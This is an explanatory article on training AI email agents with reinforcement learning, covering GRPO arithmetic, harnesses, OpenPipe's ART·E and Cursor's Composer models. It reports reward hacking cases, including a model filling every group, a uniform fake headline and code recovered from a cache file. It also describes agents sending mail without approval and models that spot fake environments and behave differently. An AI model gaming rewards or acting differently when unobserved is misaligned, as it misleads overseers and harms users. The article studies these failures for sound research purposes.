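# Training AI agents to handle email and similar tasks from start to finish, and why it draws on feedback from real use

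## What does it mean for a model to handle email from start to finish?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. An email agent can search messages, open attachments, look at a calendar, write a reply and, if its user permits, send it. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, contrasts a chatbot, which helps its user phrase an email, with an agent, which could in theory handle the whole exchange, from the incoming message to the sent reply.

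Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released agents of this kind in September and October 2026. Besides teaching a model to write well, developers of these agents let it attempt whole tasks, score the results, and change its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, or RL. It requires a person or program that can judge whether a task went well, which is easy for a sum and hard for a letter to a supplier. Many developers think that only use with real tools and real users can show whether such a task went well, and that agent research and product work therefore become one job.

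### One invoice, step by step

Suppose an office manager types, "Find the supplier's last invoice, check it against the order and reply." She ordered 40 desk lamps, but the supplier has billed her for 44.

A language model can't do any of this alone, because it only produces text. *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture by Lambert from a course on training methods, explains how tools get around this limit. The model's instructions list the available tools, each with a name and the fields it accepts. When the task needs a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, such as `search_mail(from: "lamp supplier", has_attachment: true)`. Software around the model detects the call, runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then writes either another call or a final answer, which contains no call and so ends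 the loop.

The software around the model is called the harness. It runs the loop, supplies the instructions, shortens histories that have grown too long and enforces permissions. The model can use the mailbox only by writing requests, which the harness acts on. This affects where a prohibition should be implemented, a question discussed later.

The full record of one attempt, with every model step, call and result, is a trajectory. A short trajectory for the lamp invoice might run like this:

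| Step | What the agent does | How a valid call can still be the wrong act |
|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | Searches for messages from the supplier with attachments | The newest hit is a payment reminder with last month's invoice attached |
| Read it | Opens the attachment | The supplier sent a corrected version an hour later, in another thread |
| Find the order | Searches the orders folder | The folder holds the original order and an amended one, and the agent opens the original |
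| Compare | Sets 44 lamps against 40 | The manager agreed to four extra lamps by phone, and no document mentions it |
| Draft a reply | Writes an answer in the thread | "Reply all" copies in a customer whom a colleague had added |
| Send | Sends the draft | The manager wanted to read it first |

Every call in that table is well formed, so the mail program accepts it and returns no error. Checking only the format of the calls therefore tells a developer very little about whether the agent can do the job. Lambert ranks tests of tool use in four levels, from lowest to highest: correct format, choice of the right tool, consistency over repeated trials, and complete tasks with a check on the result. Tests at the lower levels miss most of the mistakes above. An agent that sends the draft too early, for example, has still chosen the right tool and called it correctly.

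The mistakes also differ in how easily the agent can fix them. After a bad search it can read the results and search again, but once it has sent the supplier a message accepting the bill for 44 lamps, it can only apologise in a second message.

At the end of a trajectory, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, which training tries to raise. The grader may be a program, a second model with a checklist, or a person. A program could confirm that the reply went to the supplier in the right thread and named the four surplus lamps, but not easily that the manager would have been glad to see it sent.

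A grader that looks only at the end result has a further blind spot. Isa Fulford, a researcher at OpenAI, described it in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, a podcast episode from 2025. An agent, she said, could complete its task and still do a good deal of harm on the way. Her example was a shopping agent that buys a hundred versions of a product to make sure the customer likes one of them. The email equivalent would be an agent that settles the lamp question correctly after writing to five of the supplier's staff. (OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent in favour of ChatGPT Work, as the company notes on its help page *ChatGPT agent*.)

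### Scripts and end-to-end training

An older way to automate the lamp invoice is for a programmer to fix the order of the steps in advance. The program fetches the newest attachment from the supplier, has a language model extract the quantity and the total, looks up the order number in a database, and fills in one of two letter templates. The language model does only small jobs, at points the programmer chose. Such a pipeline is easy to inspect, and when it fails, it tends to fail in the same way each time.

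The alternative is to give the model the goal and the tools, let it choose its own steps, and train it on the outcome of the whole task. Developers call this end-to-end training. Fulford and her colleague Josh Tobin argued for it in an earlier 2025 episode, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. They led Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations.

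Tobin based his case partly on a failure at a startup, where he had built agents as a graph of operations, with language models at some of the nodes and human-written logic connecting them. He quickly had a working prototype, but it broke down in real use. He gave two reasons. The designers could not foresee every situation the agent would meet, so the graph lacked branches it needed. The models at the nodes also often made poor decisions, because their makers had trained them only on similar tasks. He tied both problems to what he called probably the number one lesson of machine learning, "you get what you optimize for." He argued that a team that can optimise directly for the outcome it wants will do much better than one that glues together parts nobody optimised for that outcome. Fulford added that what turns up during research can change the plan, and she doubted that anyone could write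 a program in advance as flexible as what the model learns.

The same could happen with the lamp invoice. The supplier's latest message may link to a billing portal instead of attaching the invoice. The invoice may cover two orders, or a colleague may have already answered it. A script needs a separate branch for each case, and the programmer learns that one is missing when a customer complains. An agent that has practised on many untidy mailboxes has at least a chance of understanding the unexpected result and changing its approach.

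Fulford and Tobin both still saw a role for scripts. Fulford said a hand-built graph makes a lot of sense for a specific and quite predictable workflow. Tobin advised against leaving hard rules to the model at all, so if there is a database it must not touch, human-written code should keep it out. Tobin's point matters more for email. A rule such as "Never send to an outside address without approval" belongs in the harness, where a few lines of code can enforce it regardless of what the model has learned. A firm that gets the same invoice from the same supplier every month can probably keep its script as well.

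Fulford and Tobin were promoting a product, and they supported their argument with their experience and the product's success rather than a test of a script against a trained model on the same tasks. Their reasoning about missing branches is still convincing, since anyone who has maintained such a script will recognise the problem. It is less certain that the argument carries over from research to email. Deep Research could only read, so a wrong turn wasted a few minutes, and its developers could let it wander in a way that the owner of a mailbox cannot let an email agent.

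Current products mix the two approaches. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* invites teams to describe a workflow they often carry out, and ChatGPT then helps them turn it into an agent. OpenAI's sales staff use one that gathers call notes, qualifies leads and leaves draft follow-up emails in a salesperson's inbox. People still set the process and decide where approval is needed, while the model works out the steps in between.

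### Email agents in late 2026

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that runs on its own secure computer with its own browser and works across the apps a person uses daily. A user can ask it to draft and send an email. According to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, Muse makes its own plan and goes ahead once the user has authorised it. A separate agent, Sentinel, watches for online actions that the user has not approved.

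OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, agents that keep working between conversations. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). One early case resembles the lamp invoice. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's account of a tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, "and sent it after his approval." When a dot looks for ways to help without being asked, it has only read-only tools. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Dots will soon have their own email addresses so that users can copy them in on a thread, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus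 users worldwide*.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, has been in research preview since October 21 for paying users in the United States, with a waitlist. In a sample exchange on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the user tells Duet to send a slide deck to an investor. Duet writes the email, adds a link to the supporting documents, and asks before sending it from the user's account. In July, Anthropic had already let Claude draft, send and organise Microsoft 365 mail for business customers. An administrator must first switch this on, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

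All three companies require a person's permission at some point before the agent sends an email. The technology writer M.G. Siegler ran Muse, dots and Duet on his own inbox for *Blame My AI Agent* (2026). He has come to trust them to pick out the messages that need his attention, and currently finds Duet the most useful for this. He also tried Google's agent, Gemini Spark (just renamed Tasks), and thought it worse than the others even though Google owns Gmail. But he rejects every reply the agents draft. He writes that the drafts aren't bad, but he wants to know what goes out in his name and finds reviewing drafts tedious. He is only one user, but his experience shows that an agent can do five of the six steps well and still not handle email from start to finish, and that a user may reject a draft for reasons other than its quality.

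### Where training meets the product

The practice tasks, the tools, the judgements of outcomes, and the tests before release all tie the training of such an agent to the product it will serve.

RL takes place in environments, which are practice settings with tools, data and graded tasks. For office work, these are often copies of real software. Lambert mentions that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trained in mock versions of Gmail, Notion and Slack, where a single attempt could take thousands of tool calls. The choice of tasks matters a lot because there are so few of them. Fulford told Sequoia Capital that the data for this stage is tiny compared with the text a model first learns from, and that a small, carefully chosen set can teach a new ability.

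Developers sometimes misjudge which tasks to choose. After Deep Research launched, many people used it for coding, which Fulford had not considered. Tobin admitted to Sequoia Capital that he was "kind of embarrassed" to have missed it. A little later, a member of the OpenAI team reviewed people's requests to Operator, an agent that clicks through websites. Many asked for research followed by action, such as looking into a trip and then booking it. Neither Operator nor Deep Research did both well, and this finding was one reason OpenAI combined them.

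The tools matter because a model learns its habits on whatever tools it trains with, including their quirks. *RL turns smart models into useful products*, an essay by a machine-learning researcher and former founder who writes as tmychow, describes training a model to look up figures in company accounts. The search tool kept rejecting the model's calls because the model asked for "sg&a", a standard abbreviation, and the tool recognised only "selling, general and administrative". The fix was to make the tool more tolerant. A mailbox search that finds "Invoice 0417" but not "inv. 417" would cause the same problem.

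Judgements of outcome come next, and they depend most directly on the product's purpose. Edward Sun, another member of the ChatGPT agent team, said that as long as a team can grade the result of a task, it can fairly reliably train a model to do better at it. The harder part is grading the result. A grader must decide whether the reply about the lamps should ask for a corrected invoice, offer to pay for 40, or ask the manager whether she changed the order. No general theory of good email can settle this, because the answer depends on who the users are and what they expect the agent to decide without them.

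Developers use tests before release to decide how much the agent may do. A good score means little unless the test cases resemble the mailboxes the agent will handle and were kept out of its training. Some of this testing now happens in public, on a small scale. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why dots had first gone only to the most expensive subscriptions. Altman cited the computing cost and said a limited release would help both OpenAI and its users learn how people use the feature.

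### A strong claim and a weak one

The essay by tmychow generalises from these links, arguing that RL requires "the co-design of product and research". The first, broad stage of training improves a model at more or less everything, but RL aims at a specific goal. The team must therefore know how the model fits into the finished product before it can choose the data, environment, objective and scoring rubric. Finding out what to train for is a lot like a founder's work of talking to customers. tmychow thinks few teams manage this co-design because most are not set up to both ship quickly and build reusable research tools.

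The essay is based on an experiment that trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to complete sentences in a financial memo with the right figure as the writer types. A few hours of training on a single processor raised accuracy from 43% to 93%, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4.1. Training also cut the time within which 95% of answers arrived from 2.6 seconds to 1.1, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4.1. Knowledge of the product shaped every part of the experiment, including the insistence on speed and the rule that the model should sometimes offer no completion.

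Yet no users took part, since the author used a program to generate the practice sentences from a database of company filings and graded the answers against the same data. The OpenAI researchers also described training on tasks that their team had created or collected, not on customers' reactions. Both accounts support the view that product and research belong together, but neither shows that a model has to learn directly from its users. The financial task was also easy to grade because each blank had a single correct figure, whereas few emails have a single correct answer.

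The idea that agents need feedback from real use has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, reactions from live use must update the model's weights. For example, when the manager deletes a sentence from the draft, that deletion goes into training along with thousands like it. In the weak version, real use must shape the practice tasks, graders and tests, but the model can still be trained entirely on material that developers have prepared.

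The four extra lamps show how the strong and weak claims differ. Only the manager knew about her phone call until she corrected the draft, and the agent's makers could not have written it into a task beforehand. A defender of the strong claim would train the model on her correction, because users know countless things like this and no team could write them all down. A defender of the weak claim would have a developer notice the pattern and add practice cases in which the paperwork is incomplete and the right move is to ask. The dispute is over how much is lost when the developer turns the manager's correction into practice cases, and over the drawbacks of skipping that step.

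## How does a judgement of the finished task change the model?

A grader scores a finished task with a single number, and training uses that score to adjust the billions of weights that the agent's behaviour depends on. Many developers do this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average.

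### From eight scores to new weights

The lamp invoice task can be used for training in a practice copy of the office manager's mailbox. A grading program gives 1 point if the agent leaves an unsent draft in the right thread asking the supplier about the four extra lamps, and 0 otherwise. The training software runs the model on this task eight times and restores the mailbox after each run.

The runs differ because a language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and picks each at random, according to probabilities it has just computed. It might search for "lamp invoice" in one run and for the supplier's name in another. Suppose that two of the eight runs succeed:

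| What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Read the corrected invoice and the amended order, then drafted the query | 1 | +1.73 |
| Opened the old invoice, noticed the correction, read the amended order, then drafted the query | 1 | +1.73 |
| Read the right documents and wrote the right query, but sent it without asking | 0 | −0.58 |
| Read the right documents but accepted the bill for 44 lamps | 0 | −0.58 |
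| Read the right documents but addressed the draft to a customer as well | 0 | −0.58 |
| Compared the old invoice with the amended order | 0 | −0.58 |
| Compared the corrected invoice with the original order | 0 | −0.58 |
| Found neither document and ran out of steps | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column gives each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

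The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the rarer result always gets the advantage further from zero.

Each advantage then applies to every token the model wrote in that attempt, including its reasoning, tool calls and final answer, as *Self-Credit* (2026) describes for long agent tasks. It does not apply to the emails and search results, which came from the mailbox. For each token the model wrote, calculus gives the direction to change the weights to make that token more likely at that point. Training moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative,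 by an amount proportional to the size of the advantage.

One such update barely changes the model's behaviour, but over many thousands of attempts the model becomes more likely to leave drafts for approval instead of sending them unasked. Nobody has to write a perfect reply for it to copy. However, the model must already succeed occasionally, because training can only strengthen behaviour that appeared in some attempt.

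DeepSeek's full formula also has two safeguards against changing the model too abruptly. One limits the gain from changing any single token's probability. If the model gave the token that begins a draft a 30% chance, and the limit is a fifth of that, raising the chance above 36% brings no further gain from that batch. The limit matters when developers reuse a batch for several updates, because after the first update, the attempts come from a slightly older version of the model. (Attempts by the version being updated are called on-policy data.) The other safeguard is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before RL.

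GRPO takes less computing power than an earlier method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out, and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average instead. In *DeepSeekMath*, the model gave 64 answers to each maths question, and training raised its accuracy on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

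The saving requires the model to attempt the same task repeatedly from the same starting point. In a copied mailbox, this takes only computing time, but in real use a manager makes the request once, and eight agents can't all write to her supplier.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of enlarging the advantages when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is +2.65.

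The division can also exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose all eight attempts handle the invoice correctly, and a bonus for speed raises two of the scores from 1 to 1.01. The advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, as if the six slower attempts had failed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of GRPO without the division. Here it would give +0.0075 and −0.0025, which is much closer to the small bonus the developer intended.

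If all eight scores are identical, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often with hard tasks. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail all eight 92% of the time. With 64 attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to 53%, but running them takes eight times as much computation.

Tasks that have become too easy are just as useless. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the software company Cursor's account of training its coding agent, reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during training. A team training an email agent would likewise have to find or create harder invoice tasks as the agent improved.

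### One score for many steps

The agent that sent its query without asking had found both documents, compared them correctly and written a good email. GRPO gives all of this −0.58, the same as the decision to send. The agent that began with the old invoice gets +1.73 for that detour. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment.

Averaging over many attempts solves part of the problem. The model read the amended order in six of the eight attempts, and two of those six succeeded. The advantages of the six add up to a little over +1.1, so training favours reading the amended order, even though four of them failed. For a step that all eight attempts share, the advantages add up to zero.

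This works less well as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and related techniques, published between January 2024 and July 2026. It reports that agents' trajectories run from ten to more than a hundred turns, and often to hundreds of thousands of tokens. One wrong tool call on the third turn can cause dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty. With enough attempts these misplaced penalties would still average out, but long attempts also take the most time and computation to repeat.

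Some researchers try to get more information out of the attempts they already have. One method, GiGPO, finds situations that several attempts reached and compares what each attempt did next. If three attempts got the same search results, and the one that opened the newer message did best, opening that message earns extra credit. According to *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026), such comparisons are sensitive to small or lopsided groups. Three attempts make a small group, and attempts at long email tasks soon diverge so far that few situations recur.

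Later events also make the comparison less reliable. An agent may open the right invoice and still fail because it wrongly copies a customer into an email ten steps later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, give less weight to a step's own score when later chance events explain most of the differences in outcome. They report consistent improvements on simulated benchmarks for household chores, online shopping and science experiments, none of which involves corresponding with a person.

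The cleanest way to judge a step is to return to the moment before it, try something else and compare the results. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the step's effect if the software restores the earlier state and treats both branches alike afterwards. A written log is a poor substitute because, if the result depended on something missing from the log, it may be impossible to tell even whether a step helped or harmed.

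This is a strong argument for practising email tasks on copied mailboxes. A developer can rewind a copy to the moment before the reply, but in a live mailbox the supplier has already read the reply. The log of a live task would also leave out the manager's phone call about the four extra lamps.

### Partial marks and written corrections

Developers can also grade each step of a task. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step of a solution, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. A token's advantage therefore depends on the steps that come after it but isn't lowered by mistakes made before it.

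A simpler approach is to split the final score into parts. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification* gives the example of an agent that must look up the weather in a city. The agent gets separate marks for calling the right tool, filling in the fields properly, and making exactly one call with no extra text. Developers commonly use a weighted sum of such marks as the reward.

For the lamp invoice, a developer might give 0.2 for reading the corrected invoice, 0.2 for reading the amended order, and 0.6 for the right unsent draft. The two successes would get +1.60, the three attempts that read both documents but went wrong at the end would get −0.15, and the attempt that found nothing would get −1.31. Partial marks reflect the work more fairly, and they also help with hard tasks because the scores can differ even when every attempt fails.

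But in a group of only the six failures, the mean is 0.27. The agent that sent an email without permission scored 0.4 for its reading, so its advantage is +0.89, and training makes everything it did more likely, including sending the email. The developer can prevent this by subtracting points for unapproved messages, but only if they think of it beforehand. Each mark they add is another guess about what good work looks like, and the model can earn it without finishing the job.

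A written correction can be more specific than a numerical score. In Cursor's example, a coding agent calls a tool that does not exist, gets the reply "Tool not found" and carries on. The mistake hardly affects the final reward because the agent also makes hundreds of valid calls. Cursor's training software therefore goes back to that turn and inserts a hint that lists the available tools. With the hint, the same model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. For an email task, the hint might be "The user has not approved this message", inserted just before the call that sends the message.

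Hübotter and colleagues apply the idea to whole attempts. Their method shows the model feedback on its attempt, such as the error message from a program that crashed, and recomputes the probability of each token it wrote. A token's advantage is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. Tokens that the feedback makes less likely get negative advantages, and the method barely adjusts the rest. This takes little extra computing because the model only rereads its attempt rather than writing a new one.

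On recent programming-contest problems, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) reached 48.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 41.2% with GRPO. The method also matched GRPO's final result with a quarter of the attempts.

The method depends on the model's ability to understand the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues found only slight gains with small models, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with this method than with GRPO. Training also eventually broke down unless they limited how quickly the version of the model that reads the feedback could change.

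Another test required the model to turn a request into the right tool call, with its own successful attempts as the feedback. After five hours of training, one model scored 68.5%, compared with 67.7% for GRPO, and another scored 62.1%, compared with 65.0%. The evidence for written feedback therefore comes mainly from code, where an error message shows exactly which line failed, and few office managers give such precise reasons for rejecting a draft.

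### ART·E, an email agent trained on Enron's mail

In 2025 the startup OpenPipe used GRPO to train ART·E, an agent that answers questions about the emails in a mailbox. In a conference talk about the project, *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) gives the example "When is Sherry's move to Portland targeted for?" To answer it, the agent searches for likely keywords, opens a promising message and replies with the date.

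OpenPipe needed large, untidy mailboxes, which few people will hand over, so it used about 500,000 emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed after a massive fraud. Investigations and court cases had made the emails public, and the people who wrote them had no say in this later use. According to ZenML's case study *Building ART·E* (2025), OpenPipe used 20 mailboxes for training and 8 for testing, each with at least 5,000 messages.

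The team then gave a language model a batch of emails and asked for questions that a user might plausibly ask and that those emails would answer. (Corbitt named the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro; according to ZenML it was GPT-4.1.) Each question came with its answer, a record of the emails that contained the answer, and a score for realism. The team used the scores to remove the less realistic questions, which left about 4,000.

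OpenPipe has published a large set of the questions as *enron emails sample questions*. Many are what a busy person would ask, such as "When am I flying to Munich for my Germany holiday?" Others show the limits of guessing what a mailbox's owner would ask. One, with a realism score of 0.8, asks who is president of EnronOnline, Enron's trading site, but the mailbox belongs to the president herself, Louise Kitchen.

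The agent had three tools. One searched by keyword and date and returned up to ten matches, another opened a message, and a third submitted an answer with its sources. An attempt ended when the agent answered or after ten steps.

Before any training, the team got the best results it could from existing models with written instructions alone. Corbitt recommends this to everyone, because it exposes broken tools and sometimes shows that no training is needed. The team then trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 12 questions at a time, with four attempts at each. A language model judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference answer, after some adjustment of what counted as a match.

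Correctness made up most of the reward. Corbitt said that the team added about eight smaller terms, and ZenML describes others that it tried and found wanting:

| Reward term | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | Accuracy rose from about 40% to 96% |
| Small bonus for taking fewer turns | Turns first climbed above six on average, then fell to almost one fewer than o3 needed |
| Wrong answers score far below "I don't know" | Fewer invented answers than any of the untrained models gave |
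| Partial marks for finding or opening the right email | No faster learning |
| Partial marks for taking more turns, to encourage exploration | The model repeated its last tool call until it ran out of turns |

According to ZenML, the partial marks for finding the right email probably failed to help because the model was already answering enough questions correctly. GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same question. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, four attempts all get the same result only about 16% of the time, so most groups already contain both successes and failures. At 96%, about 85% of groups would have identical results. This fits ART·E's progress, which was fast at first and then slow.

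The trained model, ART·E, reached 96% accuracy, while the best model without this training, OpenAI's o3, reached 90%. A thousand searches cost $55 with o3, $8 with the smaller o4-mini, and roughly a tenth of that with ART·E. The training run took less than a day on a single processor and cost about $80. Corbitt added that the work also took an engineer with considerable RL experience about a week, and the team ran 15 training jobs while adjusting the settings.

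Newer models have since surpassed o3, and the email example in OpenPipe's software library, *Agent Reinforcement Trainer*, now starts from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The comparison was also uneven, because ART·E had been trained on thousands of similar questions and o3 had not. The result is best seen as an early demonstration that a small team could train a cheap model to beat a much larger one at a narrow email task.

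The agent that repeated its last call until time ran out was reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Corbitt described two more cases from other OpenPipe projects. In one, a model learning to sort 16 words into four groups of four suddenly began to get perfect scores because it was putting every word in every group, and the grading program never checked the size of the groups.

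Another model was learning to write headlines for the technology site Hacker News, with a reward based on predicted votes. After about 1,200 training steps, it gave every article the same headline, "Google lays off 80% of workforce." The team fixed this by adding a second grading step that checked each headline against its article. In both projects, the reward curve had looked like a breakthrough, and the team found the problem only by reading what the model had written.

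More capable models find subtler tricks. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor had an agent delete features from working software for the model to rebuild. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code.

ART·E shows that developers can train an agent for an email task without live users, as long as they can check the answers. This counts against the strong claim, at least where the task is to find information. It is less informative about the weak claim, because OpenPipe combined real mail with invented questions. The 96% applies to questions of that kind, and OpenPipe relied on a language model's judgement of which were realistic rather than on knowledge of what people ask about their email.

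Answering questions about mail is also a much narrower job than acting on it. None of ART·E's tools could change anything in the mailbox. Every question had its answer somewhere in the mail, because the team had created the questions from the answers.

The lamp invoice is different because it is settled by a phone call, in which the manager agreed to buy the four extra lamps. The grading program in the worked example gives full marks to a draft that queries those lamps, so GRPO would make the agent steadily better at writing that draft.

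## Why train a model on the tools of the product it will run in?

Training strengthens the habits that work in the practice mailbox, and which habits work depends on the tools as well as the grader. If the released product has different tools, a habit that scored full marks in training may fail. Developers call such a difference a train–test mismatch. The most direct way to avoid one is to train the model inside the product's own harness, as Cursor does, but the model may then do worse outside that harness.

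### Twenty search results or five

Suppose the search tool in the practice mailbox returns the 20 best matches. An agent looking for the lamp invoice can search once for the supplier's name and read down the list, or it can run several narrower searches by date, attachment and order number. The grader takes off 0.05 for the extra calls. With invented success rates, the average rewards might be:

| Strategy | Tool returns 20 results | Tool returns 5 results |
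|---|---|---|
| One broad search | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Several narrow searches | 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |

With 20 results, the broad search earns a slightly higher reward, so GRPO makes it more common. Before long, all eight attempts in a group start with it, leaving no narrow search to compare it with.

Then the product ships with a search tool that returns only five results, to save computing. The corrected invoice, whose subject line is only "Re: lamps", was ninth in the list, so it no longer appears. The original invoice is second, so the agent opens it and checks the wrong document against the order, and no error message appears. A model trained with five results would have learned to use the narrow searches, which get more than twice the reward under that limit.

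Other parts of the harness have similar effects. A practice tool might return the error "Unknown field 'sender', use 'from'" after a malformed search, so the model learns that careless calls are easy to correct. If the product's tool returns an empty list instead, the agent may conclude that the invoice it was looking for doesn't exist. A harness that keeps the whole history lets the agent rely on an order number it read fifty steps earlier, but another harness may have deleted that number to make room.

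Permission prompts are the most worrying case. If the training harness stops every outgoing message for approval, and the grader ignores the attempt to send, the model isn't penalized for calling the send tool early. In a product whose user has turned on automatic sending, a model with that habit would send a supplier a draft that nobody has read.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a coding model, describes this as learning "how to solve the task under that particular harness's interface conventions". For example, a model may come to depend on the order in which the harness arranges the history, or on the harness to signal when to reflect and stop. Its behaviour then gets worse in a harness that does these things differently.

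### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) explains how the company trained a model for that agent. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the first phase, the model mostly learned to predict the next token in a large collection of code. In the second phase, Cursor trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible.

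Federico Cassano, who led the research, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor cares about "software engineering inside Cursor and inside Cursor only", so it wants all of the model's limited capacity to go towards that. Some tools are also hard to describe briefly in a prompt, and RL can teach the model the best way to use them. He thought Composer would work even without its written instructions.

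The model trained in the same harness as the released product, with equivalent tools. This takes a lot of infrastructure. Some tools, such as a search that finds code by its meaning, depend on Cursor's servers, so the company ran a second copy of its product's backend for training. Each training environment was a separate virtual machine with a browser and everything a programmer needs. Cursor's platform manages hundreds of thousands of these machines in each cluster, can start more than 500 a second, and can copy one mid-attempt. All their internet traffic passes through a proxy that limits what the agent can affect outside the machine.

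A company training an email agent this way would need disposable copies of its mail server, calendar and address book, and something like that proxy to keep practice messages from reaching anyone.

Cursor also brought part of the harness into training. When an attempt becomes too long for the model to hold at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The final reward also applies to the summary's tokens, so training makes summaries that lose a vital fact less likely. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that this consistently led to fewer errors than a separate summarising prompt, and used far fewer tokens.

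The reward reflected how the product feels to use as well. Cursor took off points for effort, *x*, a weighted mix of tokens, tool calls and turns:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The settings k and q determine the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = ½, for example, the penalty is 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The first 3 units of effort then add 2 points to the penalty, and so do the 7 units between 8 and 15. A programmer waiting for a one-line fix notices every extra step, but a few extra steps make little difference on a long job.

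Cursor deliberately made some training tools different from the product's. They could check the details of a call more strictly, to encourage precise calls. The essayist tmychow did the opposite by making the financial search tool more tolerant. Strict checks in training only cause some failed attempts, whereas in the product they waste users' time, so an exact copy of the product isn't always the best training environment.

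Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a test built from the work of Cursor's engineers, compared with 44.2% for the previous version and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. But the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives no result for the same training without product-like conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching the harness.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% in its own setup, so much of Composer 2's improvement over Kimi on this test may have come from learning to work in Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, well above both of Kimi's scores (47.3% and 50.8%), which suggests a more general improvement.

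The first Composer model also provides some evidence. In *Building Cursor Composer*, a 2025 AI Engineer talk, Cursor's Lee Robinson reported that access to the search by meaning improved the model's answers to questions about code by 23.5% in relative terms. The tool helped nearly every model, but it helped Composer especially, which Robinson attributed to Composer having practised with it. His explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied only whether the model had the tool, not whether it had trained with it.

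In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which has the same base model. The main changes were the written hints described earlier and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports the model's results on an independent index of coding tests. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's harness, slightly behind the best models of the time in their makers' own harnesses: Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code (67) and GPT-5.5 in Codex (65). When those two models ran in Cursor's harness, Composer 2.5 beat them. It also cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting, although part of that saving must come from using a smaller model.

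### When a model recognises a fake environment

Cassano gave Sequoia Capital another reason to make the training environment realistic. He said a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and that it then behaves differently, trying tricks that might earn a better reward there. He gave no figures for how often this happens.

A model could easily tell a practice mailbox from a real one, for example if every contact has an address at example.com or no thread contains a typo. It might then learn to wait for approval only in mailboxes that look like that. This is worse than a mismatch in the number of search results, because the agent would pass a test in the same fake mailbox and then act without approval in a real one.

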